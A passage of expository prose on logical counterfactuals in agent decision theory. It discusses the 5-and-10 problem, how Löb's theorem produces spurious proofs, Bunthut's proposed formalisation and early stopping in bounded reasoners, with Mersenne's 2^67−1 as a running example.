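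On this view, an agent can no longer legitimately suppose something once it has refuted it. Mersenne could ask what would follow if 2^67 − 1 were prime, but Cole could not after factoring it. Yet it still makes sense to say that if the number had been prime, three times the number would have had exactly two prime factors. A defender can reply that an agent needs suppositions only to choose. But people also use them to learn from past choices, and someone who knows she will take the $10 can still say what taking the $5 would bring. The defender could let her reason from what she had proved before the refutation, but would then have to say how much she should pretend not to know.

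Löb's theorem causes trouble for this proposal too. Suppose an agent considers only actions it has not ruled out, and first looks for a proof of "my output is not 10". If it found one, it would have only the $5 left to consider and would take it. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. The proposal correctly forbids the agent to conclude that the $10 would have paid nothing, but by then the agent has already ruled out taking it. The natural reply is to add the rule that the agent takes any action it proves it will not take. This keeps every action unrefuted until the agent chooses, but the added rule, rather than the original proposal, then secures the $10.

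The proposal must also specify which consequences of a supposition to keep. If 2^67 − 1 were prime, the 66th entry in Lucas's sequence would be 0. Someone who supposes that the number is prime and then calculates the entry gets a nonzero result, and she can derive anything from that contradiction. She could drop the calculation, the test or the supposition. Under the proposal, she drops the supposition, so how long she keeps the conclusions she drew from it depends on how fast she calculates.

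The forum writer Bunthut calls this "outthinking the counterfactual", and looks for a more principled way to construct counterfactuals in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*. Changing the truth value of one sentence is not enough, because the old proofs would still establish its double negation. Bunthut therefore selects a set of sentences that every proof of the original sentence must pass through, changes the truth values of some of them, and keeps whatever can be proved without them. This gives definite answers once someone has chosen the set, but Bunthut has no rule for choosing it.

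Another idea is to reject a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting its premise. A reader suggested this for Slepnev's model with an oracle. Slepnev replied that one can rig a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so that the test gives the wrong result.

Bunthut suggests that stopping early may often be enough. If a supposition is closer to its consequences than to the axioms, a reasoner with little time will find the consequences before the refutation. That would explain why a logical inductor run for a short time often gives sensible answers to such questions. Stopping early works for Mersenne, who could see at once what the primality of 2^67 − 1 would imply about its multiples but had no quick way to show that the number is composite. It is less reliable for an agent choosing between $5 and $10, because in a complicated universe the legitimate proof can be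 long while the spurious one is short.
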